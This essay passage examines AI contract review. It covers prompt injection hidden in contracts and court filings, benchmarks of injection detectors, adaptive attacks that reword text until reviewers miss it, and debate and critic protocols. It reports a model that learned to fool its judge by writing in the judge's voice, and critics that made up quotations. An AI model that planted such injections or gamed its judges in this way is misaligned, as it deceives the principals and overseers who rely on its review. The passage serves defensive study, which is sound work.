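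False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If each reviewer in the first example also objects to two harmless terms that the other accepts, the lists grow to 14 and 12, and the estimate rises to 14 × 12 / 8 = 21. Someone therefore has to check the objections before calculating the estimate. More review is probably worthwhile when the estimate is high, but a low estimate is not a good reason to sign.

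### Testing a panel with planted defects

Planting defects removes the need to assume that reviewers make errors independently, because the tester knows which defects were planted. If the tester plants 50 hidden concessions and every reviewer on a panel misses the same five, the panel's joint miss rate is 10%, however correlated the reviewers' errors are. If the panel also finds nine genuine defects, and these are as hard to find as the planted ones, the estimated number of genuine defects is 9 / 0.9 = 10.

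The test should report a miss rate for each kind of defect, since an average can hide a shared blind spot. This requires many planted defects. A panel that misses 5 of 50 planted defects could have a true miss rate from about 3% to 22%. If it finds all ten planted omissions, its true miss rate for omissions could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

The test also needs unaltered contracts, to expose a panel that objects to everything. If an AI model decides which objections match which planted defects, its scoring needs to be checked too. Farrag gave the AI judges descriptions of defects that had never been planted, and they wrongly credited reviewers with finding 26 out of 2,256. The judges also recognized 3,362 of 3,384 findings that Farrag had inserted as a test. Both checks are easy to copy for contracts.

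Planted defects are useful only if they resemble the ones that matter. *XLaw-JP-27B* describes a smaller model trained on 322 contract clauses containing planted one-sided terms, such as unlimited liability for one party or unilateral price cuts. Its skill at spotting these terms didn't carry over to the checklists from the official commentary. A panel could likewise do well on planted defects and still miss the consequences that an experienced adviser would raise.

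People who have seen deals go wrong are probably the best source of realistic defects, and court records contain many terms that led to disputes. A tester could put such terms into copies of old contracts similar to the one under negotiation, rather than into the live draft, where one might be missed and end up in the signed version. Some of the planted defects should reverse a usual rule, some should depend on several distant sections, and some should contradict the list of agreed points.

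Even a varied set of planted terms, like a checklist, covers only what someone thought to include. The tester should also keep the planted terms secret, since a counterparty that knows which kinds the panel catches can use other kinds.

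## Contracts written to mislead an AI reviewer

Besides hiding bad terms in a draft, a counterparty can include text aimed at the AI reviewer. A language model receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text, so a sentence in the document can influence it much as an instruction would. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text placed in a document so that an AI system will treat it as an instruction.

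People already hide text in court filings and résumés to mislead AI reviewers. According to Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a man representing himself before the Connecticut Superior Court put tiny white text in his filings that told any AI system to favor his position. The court revoked his right to file electronically. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes this as probably the first documented case in a US court. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that a Brazilian court fined two lawyers for invisible text addressed to the court's own AI tools. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of roughly 200,000 résumés. Some of the real examples in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) give the software instructions, while others add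 a hidden credential.

Invisible text is relatively easy to stop because a program can compare the text in the file with what appears on the page, but misleading text that is visible is harder to stop. *How hidden phrases in legal documents can manipulate AI review*, from the Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, uses the term "contractual steganography" for visible, correct-looking contract language that distorts an AI review without making a human reader suspicious.

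### Eleven detectors and 1,193 contracts

Several companies offer small programs that scan documents for prompt injections before a larger model reads them. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), Heimann, Taylor and Jacob tested eleven of these detectors on 683 confidential commercial contracts and 510 public ones that companies had filed with the US securities regulator. The three work for Ivo AI, which sells contract review.

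The researchers wrote twelve statements to mislead an AI reviewer about whether a contract commits a party to measurable service levels, such as a guaranteed uptime. Nine instruct the reviewer, for example to give a particular answer or to leave something out. The other three only claim that the question is already settled, which gives the reviewer a reason not to look. Two harmless statements served as controls, one an ordinary clause about sending notices and the other a request for AI reviewers to report a true fact about the contract. The researchers added each statement to 60 contracts from each collection and compared each altered contract with its original.

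The table shows results on the private contracts for five of the detectors and two general-purpose models. The last two columns give the chance that a system rated an altered contract as more suspicious than its original, which would be 50% with guessing.

| | Unaltered contracts flagged | More suspicious after a misleading instruction | More suspicious after a harmless statement |
|---|---|---|---|
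| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 68% | 35% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 37% | 36% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 90% | 83% |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 70% | 53% |
| Prompt Guard 2, small version | 0% | 51% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7% | 98% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 100% | 64% |

Heimann and colleagues conclude that none of the eleven detectors is usable for this purpose. Some flagged nearly every contract and others almost none. Horizon Labs' detector, whose training focused on injections in documents, had the highest scores but reacted almost as strongly to harmless additions. For comparison, the researchers wrote five simple search patterns based on well-known injection phrases. These caught two of the nine instructions and flagged only 0.3% of the unaltered private contracts. No detector did better on both counts.

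Contracts are difficult for detectors because they consist largely of instructions. Length makes the problem worse, because most of the detectors read a contract in pieces of a few hundred words and flag the whole document if any piece looks suspicious. The median contract had 13 pieces. If a detector wrongly flagged each piece 5% of the time, independently of the others, it would flag about 49% of contracts of that length, for the same reason that the any-objection rule stops so many harmless drafts.

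The detectors also reacted more to how a sentence was phrased than to what it asked for. In a test of 504 sentences that combined different requests with different styles of wording, the best detector flagged harmful requests 28 percentage points more often than harmless ones. The gap was 94 points for Haiku and 98 for Opus.

All eleven detectors missed claims that a question is already settled. Even when these claims appeared without a contract around them, the only detectors that caught them were a few that flagged almost any text. This is a serious gap because Heimann and colleagues expect a sophisticated counterparty to prefer such claims. The two Claude models caught a meaningful share of them after being instructed to consider both whom a statement addresses and what effect it would have.

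### A cheap model backed by an expensive one

Heimann and colleagues also had Haiku, the smaller model, read everything and Opus check only what Haiku flagged. This combination caught 90% of the instructions and raised no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for everything. Haiku had flagged the harmless request to AI reviewers in 80% of the contracts, but Opus dismissed all of these flags.

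This arrangement is the opposite of the any-objection rule, because a misleading statement gets through if either model accepts it. Opus never checks what Haiku missed, so the pair can't miss fewer misleading statements than Haiku alone, and a counterparty only has to get past the cheaper model. Opus also recognized fewer of the claims that a question is settled than Haiku did, so its check would discard some of Haiku's correct objections. The paper measures the costs in cents per contract. The saving makes sense for a company that screens thousands of routine contracts, but for a settlement that nobody can reopen, both models should read everything under the any-objection rule.

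The results for the Claude models have limits. The researchers fixed the attacks in advance rather than adapting them to the models. Both models come from Anthropic, so the test doesn't show whether other developers' models would miss the same statements. All the contracts were in English. The experiment measured whether a system could detect a misleading statement, but not how often the statement would have changed a reviewer's answer.

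In one of the paper's own checks, an OpenAI model wrote new misleading statements about other review questions without seeing the originals. Most detectors did about as well on these as before, but PIGuard and an older ProtectAI detector did much worse, apparently because they had relied on particular phrases.

### Average errors and chosen errors

A miss rate is an average over many concessions, but a counterparty needs only one that the reviewer misses. If the counterparty can guess which public models the principal uses, it can run them on its own draft and reword a hidden concession until none of them flags it. Each failed attempt takes almost no effort, and the principal never sees it.

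Suppose the counterparty tries 20 wordings, and each has an 8.5% chance of slipping past the panel, the figure calculated earlier for three reviewers with correlated errors. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.085)²⁰ = 1 − 0.17 = 83%.

At 0.8%, the figure for fully independent reviewers, the chance is 15%. Independence still helps, but mainly by raising the number of attempts the counterparty needs. For an even chance of success, the counterparty would need 8 wordings against the correlated panel and 87 against the independent one, which a program could generate and test in an afternoon.

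Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the risk to the principal, because different wordings of the same concession often fail for the same reason. In July 2026, Anthropic published results from tests of whether injected instructions could make AI agents take harmful actions. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of fifteen would have succeeded in 38% of cases, but the actual figure was 20.0%. For Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5, the chance of success rose from 0.2% with one attempt to 2.0% with fifteen.

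So 83% is probably too high for any one concession. But a counterparty can also choose which concession to hide. If the panel catches every wording of an automatic renewal, the counterparty can try a looser definition or a longer notice period.

A low success rate per attempt can also hide a high success rate per case. In another of Anthropic's tests, an attacking program had practiced on the same 40 coding scenarios against earlier models, and then had 200 attempts at each scenario against Opus 5. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. An extra filter on incoming text reduced that number to four. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it includes. A test of a review panel should likewise report both the share of wordings that get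 past the panel and the number of concessions with at least one such wording.

Tests that use fixed attacks can make detectors look much safer than they are. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with attacks that a program revised after seeing how the defended system responded. On a selection of vulnerable cases, the revised attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defenses that had done best on the fixed attacks, a group that included PIGuard.

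*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) explains how a detector can do well on average and still fail. Detectors are usually scored on how well they rank harmful texts above harmless ones in a fixed collection. An attacker needs only one harmful text that falls below the detector's threshold, and can keep changing the text until it does. When the researchers ran an existing attack on a model protected by their own detector, it succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests. The detector flagged none of them, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade it. So although Opus's ranking was perfect in the contract experiment, a determined counterparty might still find a wording it accepts.

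### Reviewers that the counterparty can't test

An obvious defense is to use reviewers that the counterparty can't run itself. A principal could keep its choice of models secret or use a model that isn't publicly available. The counterparty would then have to test its wording on other models and hope that it also misleads the actual reviewer.

The largest test of whether such texts carry over is a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead agents running on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and generally also leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

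The researchers then tried a sample of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5, the hardest model to mislead, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on one of Alibaba's Qwen models worked on Opus 4.5. Participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

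If contract reviewers behave similarly, keeping the reviewer secret protects the principal well when that reviewer is harder to mislead than any model the counterparty can practice on. Secrecy helps much less if the reviewer is weaker, because the counterparty can practice on the strongest public models. A principal should therefore give more weight to a private reviewer's resistance to misleading text than to its obscurity.

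A contract written to mislead a public model may also mislead a private version of it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that files designed to fool one version of a malware detector could also fool a retrained version that the attacker had never seen.

Private reviewers can also share blind spots. *CounterSteer* (2026) tested attacks that people had developed against other models on two unrelated open-weight models. About 7% worked when the test included its ordinary warnings against following instructions in documents, and about 25% worked without them. But the attacks that worked on one model also worked on the other far more often than chance would predict. Adding a second private reviewer would therefore help less than the low success rate suggests.

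A principal can combine public and private checks. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) studied this for watermarks, which are statistical patterns that mark text as AI-generated. It paired a detector that anyone could use with a secret test. Together they caught many texts that attackers had tuned only to the public detector, but fewer when the attackers also allowed for the secret test. For contracts, a public reviewer would let an honest counterparty fix ordinary problems before sending a draft, and a private reviewer would then check for any that remained. The counterparty would presumably learn over several deals how the private reviewer behaves.

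### Drawing the reviewers at random

A principal can instead publish a list of possible reviewers and draw a few at random once both sides have stopped editing. The counterparty can test drafts on every reviewer on the list, but it has to settle on the wording before it knows which ones will read the contract.

Suppose the list has ten reviewers and the principal draws three. If the counterparty knew in advance which three it faced, it could choose a wording that gets past exactly those. With a random draw, its chances depend on how many of the ten the wording gets past:

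| Reviewers on the list that miss the concession | Chance that all three drawn reviewers miss it |
|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 3.3% |
| 7 of 10 | 29% |
| 9 of 10 | 70% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% |

The first figure comes from counting the possible panels. There are 120 ways to choose three reviewers from ten, and all three miss the concession in only four of them. A random draw is therefore very effective against wording tuned to a few models, but it doesn't help if all the models have the same blind spot.

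Selecting reviewers at random from a list can also weaken the review if they differ in quality. A fixed panel could consist of the three best reviewers, whereas a random one will often include weaker ones. The list should contain only reviewers that the principal would be willing to rely on.

There is little direct evidence on how much the draw would help in practice. *False Floors* (2026) compared attackers that knew which model they faced with attackers that had to choose one text for a whole group of models. Attackers choosing for a group succeeded 70.2% of the time, no better than the 70.3% for a fixed text. But the fixed text was already the most successful in the collection, so there was little to gain. Not knowing the model was also a weak obstacle in that test, since about 70% of attacks still succeeded.

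A random draw loses much of its value if the counterparty can ask for another one. A wording with a 3.3% chance of getting past one randomly drawn panel would get past at least one of 20 separately drawn panels about 49% of the time. *ADS-C* (2026) and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describe the same weakness in other randomized defenses, where repeated queries with the same input can reveal what the randomness was meant to hide. *ADS-C* avoids this by always giving the same response to the same input.

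The equivalent for contracts would be to keep the same panel while the text is unchanged and carry every objection forward. If the counterparty changes an unrelated clause to get a new panel, the old objection still stands until a person deals with it. The principal, or someone both sides trust, also has to draw the panel, since a counterparty that could influence the draw would pick the reviewers it had practiced on.

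### Fewer redrafts

A limit on redrafting restricts what the counterparty can learn from the principal's own reviewers. It achieves little if the reviewers are public models and the counterparty knows which ones, because the counterparty can test drafts on the same models in private. With private reviewers, the limit can make a large difference. If each new wording has an 8.5% chance of getting past the reviewers, being allowed three submissions instead of one raises the counterparty's chance to 23%.

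In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Attackers didn't run out of ideas after the first few thousand attempts, and no number of attempts was low enough to be safe. Limiting attempts would reduce the risk roughly in proportion, at least while the chance of success per attempt is small.

Honest negotiations also need redrafts, so a strict limit would block some good deals. A less restrictive rule would have the principal's side write the replacement whenever a reviewer objects to a clause. The counterparty could accept or reject the replacement but not submit another version. The principal should also record every version, because a concession that returns in a fourth wording deserves attention even if the reviewers accept that wording.

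A detailed objection helps an honest counterparty repair a clause, but a dishonest one can learn from it what to change to get past the reviewer. A principal can give the full explanation to the person who decides on the objection and tell the counterparty only which clause needs replacing.

### Restating the deal in a standard form

The most thorough defense is to keep the counterparty's wording from reaching the reviewer. One system would convert the draft into a fixed set of entries, such as who pays, how much, when, and who can end the agreement. The reviewer would read only those entries. An instruction to an AI reviewer would usually disappear because it doesn't naturally fit any of them.

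A false claim of fact may survive when a contract is converted into standard fields before review. The résumé study cited in *ResumeShield* found that invented qualifications could work more reliably than hidden instructions, because many hiring systems convert résumés this way before scoring them. An invented degree becomes an entry under education. In a contract, a false claim that a question is already settled could likewise become an entry listing no obligation. The counterparty can also try to mislead the system that does the conversion instead of the reviewer, because that system has to read the original draft.

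Heimann and colleagues suggest checking each answer against the passage it cites, as a partial remedy for false statements. For a standard form, every entry would have to cite the words that create or exclude the obligation. A statement that lawyers have approved a clause would not be enough to show what the clause requires.

Even an accurate form offers little protection if the parties sign the original draft, since a court would enforce the draft's wording. They should sign the restated version, and it should expressly replace all earlier text. Anything the conversion left out would then normally have no effect, whether it was a misleading instruction or a concession buried in a definition. The reviewer and the principal would also both be reading the terms that bind the principal.

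Unusual terms are the main difficulty, because they may fit none of the entries. A system filling in the form could also assume the ordinary arrangement, as the models did in the bottles experiment. If the parties sign the form, that mistake becomes part of the deal, and a value community might lose an exception it had bargained for even if the counterparty didn't try to mislead anyone. Each side therefore needs to compare the form with its own list of agreed points before signing, and a person needs to look at any term that fits no entry.

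## AI systems set to argue against each other

A reviewer can notice a bad term and still let it pass, as models did in Fukui's test and in *CoworkerBench*. Switching to another developer may not help, because models from several developers share a tendency to please. Another remedy is to give reviewers opposing goals, on the view that this matters more than using different developers. If one system is rewarded only for exposing a fault in the draft and another only when the draft survives, even two copies of the same model have opposite incentives when they study a clause.

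### The debate game

The best-known version comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. They were looking for a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly, and proposed a game:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system said the most that was true and useful.
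5. One system's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning.

In the paper's example, two AI systems debate where someone should go on vacation. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide how long a passport takes, instead of comparing every detail of the two trips.

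The game can narrow much larger questions in the same way. Suppose one debater states how many primes there are below a million. It must also give the count for each half of the range, and if the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. The opponent picks a half to dispute, and they divide it again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect players, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems needing little memory but an enormous amount of time.

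Real players aren't perfect, so the proposal depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this holds. In their own experiments, two programs took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge program. The debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Unlike those pixels, an argument about a contract can be false.

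### A debate about a draft

To review a negotiated deal, one AI system would argue for the draft and another would argue against it. A person or a third system would then judge whether the draft contains a term that the principal would refuse.

Suppose a bakery is about to sign a five-year contract for flour and won't accept price rises above inflation. The attacker objects to clause 14, which lets the supplier raise its prices. The defender replies that the clause caps increases at the "reference rate" and says this rate is inflation. The attacker then points to an annex that defines the reference rate as the highest of three indices, one of which is the price of diesel. The judge reads that one definition and rules for the attacker.

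Debate could make the any-objection rule more practical. The rule produces many false alarms, and the defender in a debate does much of the sorting by showing which objections are weak.

### Judges who know less than the debaters

Early tests with language models looked promising. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Each question had two possible answers. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

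| | No help | One adviser, right or wrong | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

AI judges became more accurate when the researchers selected the debaters' most persuasive arguments, but less accurate when they did the same for a single adviser. Persuasive skill seems safer when an equally skilled opponent can reply.

The advantage was much smaller when judges could see everything the debaters saw. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and reading. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them, but the adviser was easy to beat because it had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the judge lacked the source text, but helped only a little or not at all on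 the other tasks.

A contract review can resemble either experiment. An AI judge can read the whole draft, so a debate may add little to its own reading. A principal who won't read 200 pages is closer to Khan's judges and has more to gain from a debate. In both cases, a program should check that every clause the debaters quote appears in the draft.

### Critics that find faults and invent them

OpenAI tested a simpler arrangement, with an attacker but no defender, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The company paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. It then trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to write critiques that people rated highly. CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors,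 raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. This is a reason for a principal to have a person check the AI's objections before they reach the counterparty.

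### Two copies with opposite rewards

The best evidence for giving AI systems opposed aims comes from an experiment in which one model played both sides. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) describes training a Gemini model on mathematics problems. A weaker model judged whether each answer was correct, without an answer key, and its judgments determined the reward. With this training alone, the Gemini model learned to fool the judge by writing remarks in the judge's voice, and it did so almost every time by 60% of the way through training. The judge approved more and more solutions while the share of correct solutions fell.

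In the other version, the same model also learned to criticize solutions. The judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange. If six favored the solution, the author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The author's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and didn't collapse as training went on. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of two percentage points is small, but the stability matters more, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

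The critics' training rewards also affected their behavior more than their instructions did. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and raise only important errors, while others were told to make the strongest case against the author. After training, both kinds attacked nearly everything and quibbled over how the problems were worded. These results may not apply when a principal only tells a model to be critical, because that changes the model's instructions and not what it was rewarded for in training.

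In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues also used critics that stayed fixed while the author learned, and these did no better than having no critic. That only loosely fits the view that opposition matters more than who made the critic, because a fixed critic can't adapt to an author that keeps changing. The joint training may have made the difference.

The critic also argued unfairly. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. With a weakened judge, it made up quotations and falsely accused the author of misreading the problem. A limit of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but left little room to explain a subtle error. Letting the author rebut the critic helped the weakened judge but made no difference with the normal one. According to Kenton and colleagues, a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues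 also made authors more accurate, but its critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

### A critic that may agree

Conflict may not be necessary for a critic to help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model propose solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles. The same model, in a separate role, then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers acknowledge in an online discussion of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge*, that this setup is not truly adversarial.

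The critic helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, raising the judge's score (the average of F1 for correct and incorrect solutions) by 7 to 16 points. It had no effect in the other two. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. One of the pairings where it didn't help used OpenAI's open-weight models. In a sample of correct verdicts from that pairing, the judge worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. With a critic, it mostly summarized the critic's opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a principal can test both conditions on old contracts before relying on a critic.

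The first critique produced all the benefit, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. On the programming problems, a second adviser arguing for its own solution was not an adequate substitute for the critic. A similar pattern appeared in *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, a 2026 test in which models proposed, criticized and rebutted answers. According to Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic improved accuracy, but making it better at winning added little.

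So a copy of the same model can be useful if its job is to check. It is less clear whether it must also be set to argue against the other model. None of these experiments compared cooperative and opposing critics from the same developer and from different ones, so the claim that a critic's assigned goal matters more than who developed it is plausible but unproven.

### Is a lie harder to defend?

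People judge somewhat better after reading a debate, but still not well. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Participants chose between two statements. In the main experiment, they then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, and chose again. About half had started with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group talked to a single adviser who argued for either the right or the wrong statement, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

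An accuracy of 57.6% is only slightly better than a coin toss. When the researchers pooled small groups' votes and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose to 65.3%, which is still too low to justify signing a deal that nobody can undo.

The results for AI judges were mixed. The table shows their accuracy on the same material when the researchers hadn't given them any belief beforehand.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
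|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and the loss by Gemma, a small open-weight Google model, were statistically significant. Showing a debate to a decent AI reviewer could therefore make its verdicts worse, so a principal should compare them with and without the debate.

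Other evidence on Irving's central claim is mixed. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their skill, but the judges could rely on verified quotations. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that in conversations with an AI system, true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who were unsure. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. Nobody argued the other side in those conversations, so they are better evidence of how much a judge needs an opposing debater than of how well that debater would do.

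Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss a debate after reading it. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that combined models from several developers with different assigned personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Using models from different developers may therefore matter more for the judges than for the debaters.

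Some evidence supports the related idea that checking for flaws is easier than hiding them. In every pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debater was better at checking solutions, where it scored 76% to 91%, than at producing them, where it scored 60% to 74%. However, the mistakes in those solutions were accidental. McAleese and colleagues let their contractors run an AI critic on each planted bug and asked them to keep bugs that the critic missed at least once in three attempts. The resulting bugs were noticeably harder for both the researchers and AI critics to find. A counterparty that can test drafts of a deal against the attacking AI beforehand has the same advantage.

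### A flaw that neither side can locate

The main objection to debate is that a false argument can have so many parts that nobody can find the bad one. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that in debates with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. It calls this the problem of obfuscated arguments and offers no remedy.

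For example, a computer can quickly establish that a very large number is not prime without finding a divisor. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, splits the range of possible divisors into ten intervals and says that none of them contains a divisor. The opponent knows that at least one of these ten statements is false. But for some numbers, neither debater can tell which one, because they would have to find a divisor and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

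A contract can create a similar difficulty. Suppose a small publisher would never give up the rights to its books. It is considering a draft from a distributor with these five clauses, pages apart:

- The distributor decides how much to spend on marketing.
- The publisher bears the marketing costs, which come out of its share of sales.
- Any costs that sales haven't covered after 12 months become a debt.
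- A debt above $50,000 that stays unpaid for 30 days is a serious breach.
- After a serious breach, the other side may take over the rights to the books.

Each clause is harmless alone, but together they let the distributor spend $60,000 advertising a book that hardly sells, wait, and take the whole catalogue if the publisher can't pay.

An attacker that has to pick one clause loses every time, because the defender can truthfully say that the clause is harmless on its own. The attacker has to name the harmful combination, and a draft with 40 clauses contains 658,008 sets of five. In this case a capable attacker would probably succeed by working backwards from the loss of the rights to what counts as a serious breach, and from there to the debt. But a counterparty could make the search much longer by adding dozens of other routes to a serious breach, nearly all of them harmless. A 150-word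 limit would also make it hard to explain the chain to a judge. McAleese and colleagues note that they didn't study bugs spread over many lines of a program, so their critic's success is weak evidence about clauses that are harmful only in combination.

### Putting a probability on each claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the debate game so that the attacker no longer has to find the flaw. The defender, called the prover, divides its case into smaller claims. The attacker, called the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The last round ends with a human judgment. The prover scores more the further off the estimate is, and loses if it gets the direction wrong.

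In the publisher's case, the prover might sort all the ways the publisher could lose the rights into ten groups and claim that each group is harmless. Suppose exactly one claim seems to be false, but the estimator can't tell which. It can give each claim a 90% chance of being true while giving almost no chance that all ten are. A prover that can't locate the flaw will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If it hides the flaw among ten smaller claims in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so obfuscation brings the prover almost no reward. An honest prover that has all the answers can keep choosing the worst estimates until the judge confirms that they were wrong.

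This shifts the burden of proof to the side defending the draft. If neither system can determine whether the contract is safe, that side doesn't win.

The protocol also requires the honest side to have an argument that doesn't depend too heavily on any one claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this dependence with a number ρ. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of all studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that a majority do. To overturn it, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supportive ones. If a random quarter of the supportive studies were wrong, each would have a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion would be certain to be wrong. So ρ is 1 / 0.25 = 4, however many studies there are.

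The claim that a contract is safe is usually much more delicate. If the publisher is safe only when all ten groups of clauses are harmless, a 10% chance of a flaw in each could mean that the contract is certainly unsafe, so ρ is 10. With a hundred groups, ρ would be 100. The protocol rejects arguments that are too delicate even when they are correct, so it would turn down some good deals.

Better drafting can lower ρ. The publisher could insist on one clause that preserves its rights whatever the rest of the agreement says, and another that makes any transfer invalid without its signature at the time of the transfer. If either clause would be enough on its own, the publisher loses its rights only when both fail. The chance that both fail can't be higher than the chance that one particular clause fails, so ρ falls to 1. The debate can then focus on whether anything overrides those two clauses,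 and nobody has to search 658,008 combinations.

The guarantees also require the honest prover to answer every smaller claim correctly, and each round can contain only a few claims because the estimator's work grows exponentially with their number. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, so it offers little assurance to someone signing one permanent agreement. The results are theorems about idealized players, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how well training real language models would reproduce them. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected an error in how an early version of the main theorem defined stability.

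The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then removed some of these limits. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the attacker can either dispute a specific claim or object that the whole argument is too delicate. If the defender says that 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion, the attacker wins by pointing out that one bad paper would reverse it. If the defender says that two thirds support it when there is actually no majority, checking a random paper from those said to support it has at least a one in four chance of exposing the lie.

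This guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. If every claim rests on 99 others, three levels deep, checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299 judgments. With ρ = 4, a single debate has at least a 1/4³ = 1/64 chance of catching a lie, so about 293 debates would catch it with 99% probability.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgments only as yes-or-no answers. When a contract is safe only if every part of it is harmless, ρ equals the number of parts, and debate saves no work compared with checking every part. The publisher would therefore probably gain more from making the contract clearer than from improving the debate.

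### Defects outside both sides' view

Giving AI systems opposing aims helps expose faults that a reviewer can see but has no reason to report. Suppose a cooperative reviewer fails to report 20 of every 100 hidden concessions because it notices 12 without objecting and doesn't recognize the other eight. Rewarding it for finding faults could reduce the number it fails to report to eight at best. If the AI defending the deal is a copy of the same model, it won't bring up those eight either, even if the two don't secretly cooperate.

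In the bottles experiment, the models chose the wrong price. A debate might have helped if someone had assigned one debater the right price to defend, because that debater would have had to look for arguments for it. But in an ordinary review nobody gives the debaters a list of possible readings, and they are unlikely to argue about one that neither has thought of.

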